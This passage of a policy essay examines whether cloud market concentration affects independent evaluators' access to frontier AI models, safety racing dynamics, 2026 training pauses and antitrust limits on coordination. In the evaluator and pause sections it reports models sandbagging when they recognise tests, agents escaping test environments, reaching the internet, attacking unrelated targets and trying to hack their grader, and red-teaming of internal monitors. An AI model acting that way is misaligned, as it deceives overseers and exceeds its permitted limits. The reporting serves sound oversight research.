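The Commission has proposed a Cloud and AI Development Act, which would also address demand. The Act was planned partly to meet a goal the Commission set out in 2025, to at least triple the EU's data-centre capacity within five to seven years. PYMNTS reported in June 2026 that the proposal includes new procurement rules for sensitive public contracts. If these rules steer governments towards European cloud providers, those providers will gain steady customers, which switching rules cannot guarantee. European AI developers will gain only if governments also buy their models. A public body could just as easily run a Chinese or American open-weight model on a European cloud, and the model's developer would earn little from it.

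The CMA said that sponsoring domestic capacity was for the government to decide, though it offered advice on using public procurement to strengthen competition. The government accepts that the UK cannot "own the AI stack", and its Action Plan puts more weight on AI applications and on getting businesses to adopt AI.

More money does not guarantee more computing capacity. In October 2026 Microsoft withdrew from a deal with Nscale for a data centre in Essex after Nscale learned that the site could not connect to the power grid until the 2030s, according to Telecompaper's *UK Weekly* (2026). Nscale, a British neocloud, has a large contract to supply Anthropic, so lack of money or customers was probably not the main obstacle. A faster grid connection could help a new developer looking for chips in the UK more than free egress would.

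## Access and money for independent evaluators

Outsiders who want to test the best closed models have only a handful of companies to ask. These developers choose who tests their models and on what terms, and some evaluators admit that this affects their work. On the entrenchment view, developers have this power because there are so few of them. But most of it comes from the fact that only the developer has the model and hardly any laws require it to give evaluators access. Even if there were fifty developers, each would have the same power over its own models.

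### What an evaluator needs

Suppose a non-profit wants to find out whether a new model could help someone break into a company's network. The non-profit can send the model questions through the public interface and read the answers, as any customer can. Evaluators call this black-box access. If the model refuses to help, the testers can't tell whether it lacks the skill or is following its safety training, so they need a version with the safeguards removed or reduced. Other questions require internal access to versions saved during training, the model's private reasoning, records of how the developer's employees use it, and the employees themselves.

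Evaluators need time before release, since a later warning cannot change the decision to release. They also need computing power. If they run 200 tasks ten times each and the model writes 500,000 tokens per attempt, the total is a billion tokens. At the October price of Claude Opus 5.5, that costs $20,000, not counting the text the model reads. Repeating the test on five saved versions in three different set-ups would cost $300,000.

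Testers who understand frontier models could also work for a developer. METR, a non-profit that tests the most advanced AI agents, has to compete with developers for staff, according to a post its founder wrote under the name elizabethbarnes. Independent testers also need legal protection, because a developer's terms of use may forbid the requests they have to make. Testers who make those requests anyway risk losing their accounts or being sued.

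Only the developer of a closed model can give evaluators access to it and time to test it, and the developer often supplies the computing power as well. Some donors and governments pay evaluators' staff. Evaluators' legal protection depends mostly on the developer promising not to retaliate.

### What testing from outside misses

*Clarifying METR's auditing role* quotes an early statement by METR that it had no formal arrangements with Anthropic or OpenAI, though it had tried out some tests with them and they had given it computing credits and some non-public access.

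*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) recounts a 2024 argument by Stephen Casper and others that black-box access is not enough for many rigorous audits. Suppose one prompt in 100,000 makes a model give a dangerous answer. A tester who sends 10,000 random prompts has about a 90% chance of never seeing that answer. A tester with the model's parameters can calculate which changes to a prompt make the answer more likely and use that to guide the search.

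A model that recognises a test is also harder to evaluate. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, examined a version of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025 and found evidence that it was well aware of being tested and was underperforming on purpose. Good results from such a model are not very reassuring unless the tester can read its reasoning or see how it behaves in ordinary use.

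Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) says that outsiders have usually seen only the final version of a model, shortly before release. A model could do serious damage inside the company long before then, for instance by interfering with the training of its successor. The risk also depends on how well the company monitors its models, which a tester cannot learn from the model alone. Apollo says a recent incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, arose so early in development that testing the final version could not have caught it.

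In January 2026, most evaluators still had only black-box access, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026). Developers often updated their systems without letting outsiders test them again. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) proposes a set of access levels, so that a rule could specify how much access an evaluator should get. It concedes that deeper access brings a small risk of leaks and takes up developers' staff time.

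### Access in 2025 and 2026

The best-known evaluators already had more than black-box access. OpenAI said in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025) that the US and UK governments' AI safety institutes, METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs received early versions of o3 for testing, as well as the final release candidates. METR reported that one of its employees spent three weeks in early 2026 attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring systems and found several new vulnerabilities.

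According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and some private information about how they used those models. METR concluded that the companies' own AI agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", in which agents run without people knowing.

In September 2026, Anthropic promised evaluators "employee-like" access, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, soon promised the same. The arrangements differ a good deal.

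| Evaluator and host | Access | Money and computing | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic, from October 2026 | Six staff with company equipment, workspace and internal tools | METR takes no money from AI companies but uses free tokens | Anthropic can require redactions |
| Accenture at Anthropic, announced September 2026 | Access comparable to an employee's | Anthropic pays | No agreed standards yet for access or reporting |
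| Apollo Research at OpenAI, from November 2026 | Six staff for four months, with selected models, saved versions and training data | OpenAI supplies the computing for tests | OpenAI can request redactions and limits what Apollo can publish from talks with employees |
| Transluce at OpenAI, from December 2026 | A handful of models for six weeks, with their raw reasoning | No payment; OpenAI covers computing | OpenAI approves the staff; no publication of results on internal-only models |

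Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models, and METR also have agreements with OpenAI. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes the arrangements with all four evaluators as a pilot. Transluce, a non-profit research lab, says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is not comparable to an employee's. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also found the pilot much more restrictive than Altman had promised. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of evaluators but thought OpenAI was retreating from its pledge.

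According to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026), Apollo itself has since complained that OpenAI narrowed the pilot, which may leave Apollo unable to determine whether the models could act against users or whether the safeguards would detect it. Apollo can explain the limits of its work publicly, a right that Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls an essential part of the agreement.

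Deeper access did not guarantee public evidence at Anthropic either. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators could publish their main conclusions, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence they had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. When a House of Commons committee asked about the redactions, White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, refused to supply the unredacted report and accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work".

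Government evaluators also depend on developers' cooperation. The UK AI Security Institute has tested OpenAI models with reduced safeguards. OpenAI says that in some outside cybersecurity tests, including one run by the institute, the models reached the public internet and exceeded the tests' intended limits. A developer may therefore have good reasons to restrict such tests that are unrelated to hiding its results.

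### Who pays

METR says most of its funds come from donors, including foundations and the UK AI Security Institute, and that it has a small contract with the EU's AI Office. It takes no funding from AI companies and cannot accept donations from frontier developers' employees. But it uses "significant free tokens", and OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Amazon and Google DeepMind are among the companies that have provided access and tokens.

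Some of METR's support comes from Amazon and Google, which are also cloud providers. But METR needs the tokens mainly to use particular models, which no other supplier can offer without the developer's consent. Losing the tokens would raise METR's costs, but it could not continue its work on unreleased models without access to them, even if it could pay for every token.

Other arrangements bring evaluators closer to their hosts. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years, according to *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic's share would be about $200 million a year, roughly 0.3% of its revenue at the third-quarter rate. Accenture also makes money by helping businesses use AI, so it gains when they trust the technology. In *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, Stanciuc (2026) points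 out that Anthropic thinks pooled or government funding would be better.

Goodfire's findings at OpenAI are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz thinks this looks more like contract work than outside assessment, and cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion.

More than 100 people signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter that addresses these conflicts. The letter would rule out evaluators that a developer owns, that do other significant business with it, or whose pay depends on what they find. It also calls for funding that would continue after an unflattering report. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) includes a criterion similar to the first, that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate.

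If every developer paid into a pooled fund, another body could choose the evaluators and pay them. A levy of 0.1% on Anthropic's third-quarter revenue would have raised $17 million, so money need not be scarce. But with only a few developers paying, the fund would lose a large part of its income if one chose to leave.

### Does a small frontier give developers more power?

METR's own account is the best evidence that needing access to companies affects evaluators' work. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR says that it depends on good working relationships with the companies and that this affected how it ran the exercise. Companies could withdraw silently, METR set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions, and it sometimes held back unflattering claims. METR takes no money from these companies, so the pressure must have come mainly from its need for access.

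Having more frontier developers would ease some of this pressure. If four developers matter and one stops cooperating, METR loses a quarter of the companies it wants to study, whereas with twenty it would lose only a twentieth and could be blunter. But this works only if the developers are interchangeable. If the company with the most dangerous model refuses access, an evaluator can't learn much about that model by studying nineteen weaker ones.

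Depending on a developer has not stopped METR from disagreeing with it publicly. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. METR staff were working with internal access at Anthropic when METR published the review.

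Two months earlier, Gyges (2026) had argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR was too close to Anthropic and too short of staff to hold it in check. METR's public disagreement answers part of this, but not Gyges's other objection, that Anthropic can take away any authority METR has.

More developers might also mean more secrecy. Anthropic said it removed METR's evidence because rivals could use it, and a company with ten close rivals has more reason to worry about this than one with three. Competition could therefore give evaluators more companies to work with but allow them to publish less about each one.

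### Small developers and open-weight models

METR's past partners on risk assessments are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, all of them large. This is partly because METR studies the most advanced agents. A small developer with a strong model would have to compete with those companies for the same few evaluators, and it would have fewer engineers available to set up secure access and answer questions.

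Evaluators can test open-weight models without the developer's permission or an account that the developer could close. Anyone can download Kimi K3.1 Pro, study its parameters, and retrain it to see what it does without its safeguards.

The evaluator still needs computing power, so the cloud market matters a little. A model with a trillion parameters fills about 25 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each. Servers usually hold eight chips, so the evaluator might rent four servers, for a total of 32 chips. At $3 an hour per chip, a week would cost about $16,000. If the model is popular, the evaluator could instead buy tokens from one of several companies that serve it. The evaluator can use whichever provider is cheapest, since moving a finished model between clouds costs almost nothing.

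Open-weight releases let many more people test the finished model, but they don't give outsiders time to test it before release. Nobody can recall the parameters once they are public, so a dangerous ability that testers find a week later is already available to everyone. Outsiders also don't see the training data, the earlier versions or how the developer uses its models internally, all of which the developer still controls. METR could review the methods OpenAI used to assess its open-weight gpt-oss models only because OpenAI cooperated.

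### More developers, the same evaluators

Apollo's pilot at OpenAI takes six people four months, or 24 person-months. If every frontier developer needed one such assessment a year, four developers would need the equivalent of eight full-time staff, and twenty would need 40. METR lists 25 technical staff, and six of its employees are working at Anthropic. If there were twenty developers and no more evaluators than today, most developers would get a shorter assessment or none.

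The number of evaluators could grow if there were more work for them, and the money from Accenture and Anthropic may pay to train some. But experienced staff take years to train, and developers are hiring the same people. Twenty developers might not all need a four-month assessment, because some would have models well behind the best ones, whose abilities evaluators would already know. A fragmented field would probably get more black-box testing in total but less deep internal testing, at least for the first few years.

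Fewer, larger developers can at least afford to host evaluators, and they can copy one another quickly. The AI Evaluator Forum's letter links to posts by the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, and by Elon Musk, about embedding evaluators. But if all the large developers offered only the narrower access that OpenAI has given, evaluators would have few other companies to turn to.

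### Safe harbours and the EU's code

In 2024, Shayne Longpre and others proposed safe harbours for good-faith evaluators. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), the proposals include legal protection from retaliation and technical protection from account suspension. If a researcher tried to get a chatbot to explain how to make a weapon, in order to report the weakness, a legal safe harbour would stop the developer from suing the researcher for breaking its terms. A technical safe harbour would stop the developer from blocking the researcher's account, or give the researcher a way to get it back.

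Safe harbours would help people who test public models without a contract, especially if the models are closed. They would also reduce the developer's power as a gatekeeper, because researchers would not need its favour. But a promise not to punish testing does not oblige the developer to provide an unreleased model, a model's reasoning or a version without safeguards.

The safety chapter of the EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) covers models advanced enough to pose what EU law calls systemic risk. Developers that sign it must have qualified, independent outsiders evaluate these models, unless a model is "similarly safe" to one that already complies or an early search finds no qualified evaluator. The code gives a public call open for 20 business days as an example of such a search. The *Position Statement* from interface, a European policy research group, likewise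 recommended outside assessment unless a four-week search failed.

After release, signatories to the code must give enough outside evaluators free access to the model, its reasoning where available, and the version with the fewest safeguards, unless the model is similarly safe to another model. Under the code's safe harbour, signatories must not retaliate, legally or technically, against evaluators who follow certain rules, such as not deliberately disrupting the service. Signatories can normally delay publication of the evaluators' findings by no more than 30 business days.

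The exemptions could matter more if there were many developers. If twenty were looking for evaluators and only a few qualified ones were free, more developers could truthfully say that they had searched and found nobody. The "similarly safe" exemption would spare evaluators from repeating a full assessment on every follower's model. But it depends partly on comparing scores in standard tests, and a developer can do well in those tests without having the same safeguards or monitoring.

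*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* also notes that the code requires "appropriate" access without specifying what that means in practice. A developer could therefore sign the code and still argue with an evaluator over whether appropriate access includes a saved training version or two more weeks.

### What the cloud has to do with it

Eliminating cloud switching costs would not remove Anthropic's power to redact METR's evidence or OpenAI's power to approve or reject Transluce's staff. Those powers come from owning the models and from contracts with the evaluators.

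Cloud companies matter more to independent evaluators as model developers than as cloud providers. Google and Amazon decide who gets access to their unreleased models, as Anthropic does with its own. Lock-in could still have left evaluators with fewer companies to turn to if it reduced the number of frontier developers, but the evidence that it did is weak. Stronger competition between clouds would mainly lower the cost of testing open-weight models, which are already the easiest to access.

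A law requiring developers to admit evaluators would affect access more than the number of developers would. Without such a law, every developer could refuse, whether there were three or fifty.

EU rules only partly require developers to give independent evaluators access to their models. The Code of Practice is voluntary, and a developer can show in other ways that it complies with the AI Act, according to *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to request access to models. It could use outside evaluators' findings to decide where to look, but that would not give those evaluators a right of access.

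American law is patchier. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) describes an Illinois law that, from 2028, will require large frontier developers to undergo annual independent audits of their catastrophic risk assessments. California passed a law to certify independent evaluators, but it does not require developers to use them. Members of Congress have proposed going further, including placing government evaluators inside companies.

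When developers have no duty to support outside evaluation, their promises can be quite weak. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored OpenAI's framework 25% on having outsiders replicate its tests. In the framework, OpenAI promised independent evaluation of a model's abilities only where it thought deeper testing was necessary, and then only "when available and feasible". OpenAI has offered more in its 2026 pilot, but it can decide not to renew the pilot.

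A duty to hire an evaluator would not be enough if the developer could choose and pay a friendly one. Kalkar and colleagues warn that mandates without well-designed institutions could let the industry capture its own overseers. They add that businesses using AI need independent tests of how it works in their own setting, but rarely have the information from developers to run them. A bank that uses a model to screen job applicants might get no help from an audit of whether that model could assist a terrorist, even if the developer had given the auditors months of access to its offices.

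## Market concentration and competition over safety

Evaluators can report how careful a developer is but cannot make it more careful. Competition might make developers more careful or less. If cautious companies fall behind hasty ones, having more rivals increases the pressure to cut corners. If customers and staff prefer cautious companies, they can leave a careless developer more easily when it has more rivals. Cloud lock-in matters here only insofar as it affects the number of frontier developers.

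### A race in which caution costs speed

In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman present the pessimistic view as a small mathematical model. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum, µ, and chooses a safety level, *s*, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest score, its capability minus its safety level, wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

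Each team values its own success at 1, a rival's success at 1 − *e*, and a disaster at 0, where *e* measures how hostile the teams are. When *e* is 0, a team doesn't mind who wins, and when *e* is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team can gain by changing its own choice alone.

Suppose µ and *e* are both 1, and two teams each choose a safety level of 0.5 without knowing either team's capability. Each has a 50% chance of winning. If one team cuts its safety by 0.01, its chance of winning rises to 51%. Winning is worth 0.5 more to it than losing, so the extra percentage point raises its expected payoff by 0.005. But it would have won half the time anyway, and in those cases a disaster is now one percentage point more likely, which lowers its expected payoff by 0.005. These cancel out, so neither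 team has a reason to change its safety level, and the risk of disaster is 50%.

With five teams at the same safety level, cutting safety by 0.01 still raises a team's chance of winning by one percentage point, from 20% to 21%, and that increase is still worth 0.005. But the team would have won anyway only a fifth of the time, so it loses only 0.002 from the lower safety. Teams therefore gain by cutting safety until it falls to 0.2, where the gain and the loss are both 0.002 and the risk of disaster is 80%.

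In general, the safety level in this case is µ/(*en*), where *n* is the number of teams, up to a maximum of 1. If each team knows only its own capability, *x*, it chooses *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1), so weak teams take the most risk. If everyone knows everyone's capability, the strongest team wins and chooses its lead over the second team divided by *e*. Both of these also stop at 1. With µ set to 1, the formulas give these risks of disaster:

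| What teams know | Two teams, *e* = 1 | Five teams, *e* = 1 | Two teams, *e* = 0.5 | Five teams, *e* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 80% | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own | 67% | 83% | 56% | 72% |
| Everybody's | 67% | 83% | 42% | 67% |

In every row of the table, having more teams raises the risk of an AI disaster, and less hostility between teams lowers it. The risk is also higher when teams know their own or each other's capabilities than when they know nothing, which surprised Armstrong and colleagues.

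More teams usually mean more risk, but the reverse can be true when skill matters much more than risk-taking and each team knows only its own capability. If µ is 5 and *e* is 0.5, for example, the risk is 3% with two teams and 1.3% with five. Only weak teams take risks in that case, and the best of five teams is rarely weak.

The bottom row is probably closest to today's frontier, because public tests rank new models soon after their release. In that case, the number of teams matters only because it affects the size of the leader's lead, which averages a third of µ with two teams and a sixth with five. Four frontier companies a few weeks apart could therefore be more dangerous than ten with a leader a year ahead.

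### What the model leaves out

The model by Armstrong and colleagues has one race and one winner, but real developers release a new AI system every few months, and one that comes second can still sell a great deal. The teams in the model cannot make agreements, though Armstrong and colleagues suggest that merging or building trust would reduce the danger. In *ai arms race*, an online discussion of the paper, one reader proposed adding a government regulator. Another comment was that developers have some incentive to be safe because an unsafe system may not work well in the real world.

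The model's result depends most on its assumption that safety lowers a team's score. If customers cared enough about safety for precautions to raise the score instead, every team would choose total safety, however many teams there were. The disagreement between the two theories is therefore largely about whether caution reduces or increases a developer's business.

### Whether buyers pay for safety

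*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) models a provider that sells access to its AI to other firms, which bear some of the cost when the AI is unsafe. Those firms will pay more for a safer model, so the provider invests in safety to charge higher fees. It generally invests more when the firms compete with each other. This competition is among the provider's customers, so the result doesn't show what would happen if there were more frontier developers.

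A developer's incentive to invest in safety also depends on whether customers can tell how safe its model is. Suppose a safeguard costs £100 million, and customers would together pay £150 million more for a model that has it. A developer that can prove it has the safeguard makes £50 million. If customers have to take its word, they may pay nothing extra, in which case the developer loses £100 million. More competitors wouldn't solve this, because customers still couldn't compare how safe the models are, but independent evaluation might.

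A dominant developer has even less reason to spend on invisible safeguards. A failure may eventually become public, and customers who have an alternative will then leave. If a company earns £10 billion a year and has a one-in-ten chance of a scandal that would drive away 30% of its business, avoiding the scandal is worth up to £300 million a year. If the company has no serious rivals and would lose only 3%, avoiding it is worth up to £30 million. This is the best argument for competition as a safeguard, and it holds even if buyers know nothing until the scandal breaks.

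Market concentration could also help safety. A dominant company can take its time because no competitor is about to overtake it. It also has more to lose if the public turns against AI. If a disaster cut total spending on AI by a tenth, a company with the whole market would bear all of that loss, while a company with a quarter of the market would bear a quarter of it.

Neither kind of market does much for people who are not customers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the example of AI that makes sexual images of people without their consent, where much of the harm falls on victims who didn't buy the product. The report also warns that a developer that delays a release for more testing may lose market share to a less cautious one. The previous edition, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), cited economic theory suggesting that markets with a strong first-mover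 advantage reward risk-taking. It added that companies' interest in their reputation might discourage this in the long run, and that nobody had directly studied safety investment in the AI market.

### The race to the top

Dario Amodei of Anthropic thinks staff can push AI companies toward responsible practices where customers may not. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he describes asking recruits who joined because of such a practice to tell the companies they turned down. After a few recruits do so, he writes, those companies "become much more interested" in the practice. Amodei calls this a "race to the top", but admits that it works best for a company in the lead and that being in the lead also speeds up the whole field.

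This account comes from an interested party and includes no figures. OpenAI did copy Anthropic's promise of employee-like access for evaluators but then offered less, so rivals may be more likely to copy a competitor's announcement than its practice.

The mechanism works only if recruits can turn down one company for another. Three or four companies competing for the same few hundred researchers would probably be enough, and a start-up that can't match their pay would add little pressure.

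### What developers promise if a rival goes ahead

Some developers' safety policies let them change their safeguards in response to competitors. In the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, publicly disclose the adjustment and judge that it would not meaningfully increase the risk of severe harm. Similarly, Anthropic's October 2024 Responsible Scaling Policy said the company might lower its safeguards if a rival reached the same danger threshold without equivalent protection, because Anthropic's own contribution to the risk would then be small. Anthropic would also have to acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to act.

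If anyone can already buy a model that helps build a weapon, a single company achieves little by withholding another. But if every developer follows this reasoning, the least careful one can weaken everyone's safeguards.

The number of developers matters most directly here. If each developer has an independent 10% chance in a given year of releasing a dangerous model without proper safeguards, the chance that at least one of a developer's rivals does so is 27% with four developers in the market and 86% with twenty. The conditions in the clauses would prevent some of the loosening, but each company judges for itself whether it has met them.

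### Safety ratings

The Future of Life Institute grades AI companies on safety. Between December 2024 and December 2025, Anthropic's grade rose from C to C+, OpenAI's from D+ to C+ and Google DeepMind's from D+ to C. Chinese developers were catching up during that year, so growing competition did not stop the leaders from improving their grades.

I wouldn't put much weight on the trend, though.

The institute changed its indicators between editions, and its grades depend heavily on what companies publish about themselves. A company can also raise its grade by writing a better policy, which rivals may copy sooner than they would copy costly restraint.

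### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI paused some training twice in 2026. In August it announced a two-week pause in some reinforcement learning (training by trial and error). According to its *Managing frontier AI risk*, the company then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) links to a report that OpenAI's agents had escaped a secure test environment "again".

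In an earlier incident, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) describes a swarm of agents that attacked targets unrelated to its task and tried to hack the system that was grading it. The pauses show that a developer will stop for a couple of weeks when something has visibly gone wrong, but they are poor evidence of what it would do before an accident, when the danger is uncertain and rivals are still working.

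Anthropic's delay is a better test. ABC News reported it on 30 November in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). Anthropic put off pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, from November to January. In a statement quoted in StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), Amodei explained that Anthropic wanted better alignment and security for its model weights (the parameters a thief would need to copy the model). He wrote that no incident had prompted the delay, and called six weeks "very substantial" when American developers are rarely more than a few months apart.

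The AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress, thinks the effect is much smaller. Lifland (2026) reports in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that the six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days in the project's model, because Anthropic's research continues in the meantime. Lifland suspects that this estimate is slightly too low.

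If that is right, Anthropic also loses little ground in the race by delaying, so the delay is weaker evidence of self-sacrifice than it looks. The delay could still be worthwhile, because a thief can't steal a model that Anthropic hasn't yet trained, and six weeks may be enough to fix a security weakness. The forecast measures only the delay to capabilities, so it leaves out this benefit.

Amodei has also proposed waiting 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger new model to help build its successors. Anthropic will try a 14-day version. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) used the AI Futures Project's model to estimate how a waiting period would affect the arrival of superintelligence. Lifland estimated the effect on two earlier milestones.

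| Waiting period | AI that fully automates AI research (Lifland) | AI that can do nearly all white-collar work (Lifland) | Superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks later | About 4 weeks later | 37 days later |
| 60–90 days | About 2 months later | 3.5–5 months later | 126 days later, for a 60-day wait |

The delay can be longer than the waiting period because each new AI model helps to build the next, so when one arrives late, the next does too. Researchers limit this effect by continuing to use the previous model, which is only slightly worse. In September, Amodei hoped that pacing might provide "an extra year or two". By these estimates, a 60-day wait would provide about a third of a year. The two sets of figures come from the same model, so neither confirms the other, and Lifland describes the uncertainty as high.

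### Can a few companies agree to slow down?

In July 2026, employees of frontier developers published *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement with 1,386 signatures. They wrote that each company and country faced intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone, and asked the US government to support work on tools for a coordinated slowdown. The signatories describe much the same problem as Armstrong and colleagues, and propose an agreement to solve it.

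Companies should find it easier to check on one another when there are few of them, since four companies form six pairs and twenty form 190. Amodei's plan relies on evaluators inside each company to verify that it is keeping its promises, as supervisors sometimes do inside banks. But a promise to slow down is harder to check than a promise to stop, because evaluators would have to judge whether a company was doing less research than it otherwise would have. Anthropic has already removed evidence about the speed of its research from METR's published report.

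The larger problem with a pause is the developers who don't join it. Moonshot is only about three months behind the American developers, so a Chinese company might take the lead if they all stopped for four months. Amodei estimates that the American lead is rarely more than 6 to 12 months. Lifland argues that making AI safe will take many years of slower progress, far longer than that lead, and so probably requires a deal with China.

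A slowdown would also leave followers with less to distil, so Chinese developers would probably slow down somewhat too. Nobody knows by how much, and these developers could respond by doing more of their own research.

On 29 September 2026, six American AI developers signed a limited, voluntary accord with President Trump on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). They did not agree to slow their work. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the accord's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

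### What antitrust law allows

Competition law exists partly to stop rivals from agreeing to compete less. An agreement among the leading AI developers to hold back better products looks much like one among manufacturers to limit output, whatever the motive. When there are fewer developers, such an agreement is easier to make and covers more of the market, so competition authorities have more reason to object.

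American courts distinguish "naked" restraints, which serve only to suppress competition, from arrangements they judge under the "rule of reason" by weighing the effects on competition. Common testing standards or shared warnings about a dangerous ability have a good chance of being upheld under the rule of reason. An agreement on when to release models is much riskier.

Safety is a weaker defence to an antitrust claim than one might expect. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled against the National Society of Professional Engineers, which had barred its members from competing on price. The society argued that low bids would lead to cheap and dangerous buildings. The court held, in effect, that a defendant cannot justify an agreement by arguing that competition itself is harmful. The claim that competition makes AI developers cut corners is uncomfortably close to the argument the court rejected.

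On 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei first called for a slowdown, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google. They allege that the chief executives' public replies to Amodei's essay were part of an illegal agreement that would make their subscriptions less valuable. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs do not object to a company slowing down alone or to companies asking the government for rules. The plaintiffs will have to show that publicly welcoming a proposal amounts to an agreement, which may be difficult. Anthropic's delay two months later is the kind of decision they say is legal, if Anthropic made it alone.

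Amodei had anticipated the problem and asked the government for a narrow waiver covering "certain kinds of safety conversations". Sam Altman of OpenAI replied that the companies did not need to wait for one. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reports that senators had already tried to write a narrow antitrust exemption into the annual defence bill.

Most antitrust experts who answered a question from the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby group, opposed a formal antitrust exemption for joint work on AI safety (*AI & Antitrust*, 2026). Several preferred guidance, such as a "business review letter", in which the Department of Justice tells companies in advance whether it intends to challenge their plan. One warned that industries have long used safety to justify anticompetitive standards. Miller, an antitrust lawyer, argues in *4 Paths To AI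 Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing routes leave more room for joint safety work than the debate over an exemption suggests.

EU and UK law also prohibit agreements that restrict competition, but both exempt some that benefit consumers. To qualify, an agreement must restrict competition no more than necessary and must not eliminate it in a large part of the market. The second condition would be hard to meet if every leading developer joined a slowdown, but one that only some of them joined would do less good.

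A law requiring every developer to slow down would avoid most of these difficulties, because the companies would be obeying the government and would not need to make an agreement with one another. Members of Congress have proposed giving the government this power.

### Who gains from a slower race

Opponents of big technology companies and a government that wants AI to advance faster both suspect the AI companies' motives. Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of firms that want both new regulation and an antitrust exemption (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). The Trump administration later called the companies' request "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call it a ruse.

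Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, grants that commercial races make AI more dangerous, but points out that Anthropic was winning this one and preparing to sell shares when Amodei asked everyone to slow down. An equal slowdown would keep the leading developer ahead, and Amodei's own essay lends the critics some support. It says that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage".

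Whether a rule protects the leaders depends on its design. A testing requirement that cost every developer $50 million a year would take about 0.07% of Anthropic's revenue, at its third-quarter rate, and about 5% of Moonshot's. This would protect the leaders, even if nobody intended it to. A rule that exempted small developers, or had the government pay for the testing, would not have this effect.

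A waiting period that applies only to models significantly more capable than earlier ones would affect the leader more than its followers. The leader would wait 60 days before using its new model for research, while a follower may not have to wait at all. This would narrow the leader's advantage, so a company that wanted only to protect its lead would have little reason to propose it. Leading companies would gain from an agreement among themselves that also kept newcomers from getting chips or customers, but Amodei's published proposals do not include that. A broad antitrust exemption could make such an agreement easier to hide, which is a good reason to keep any exemption narrow and to let outsiders see what the companies discuss.

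## Regulators' leverage over cloud and AI companies

A government that wants to stop a training run or keep a dangerous model off the market has to find out who is training what, and then make the company obey. Proponents of oversight through cloud providers think the providers could help with both, because many developers train on rented machines. But governments also buy from these companies, compete for their investment and rely on their technical knowledge, which may make regulators reluctant to use their powers.

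### The cloud provider as a checkpoint

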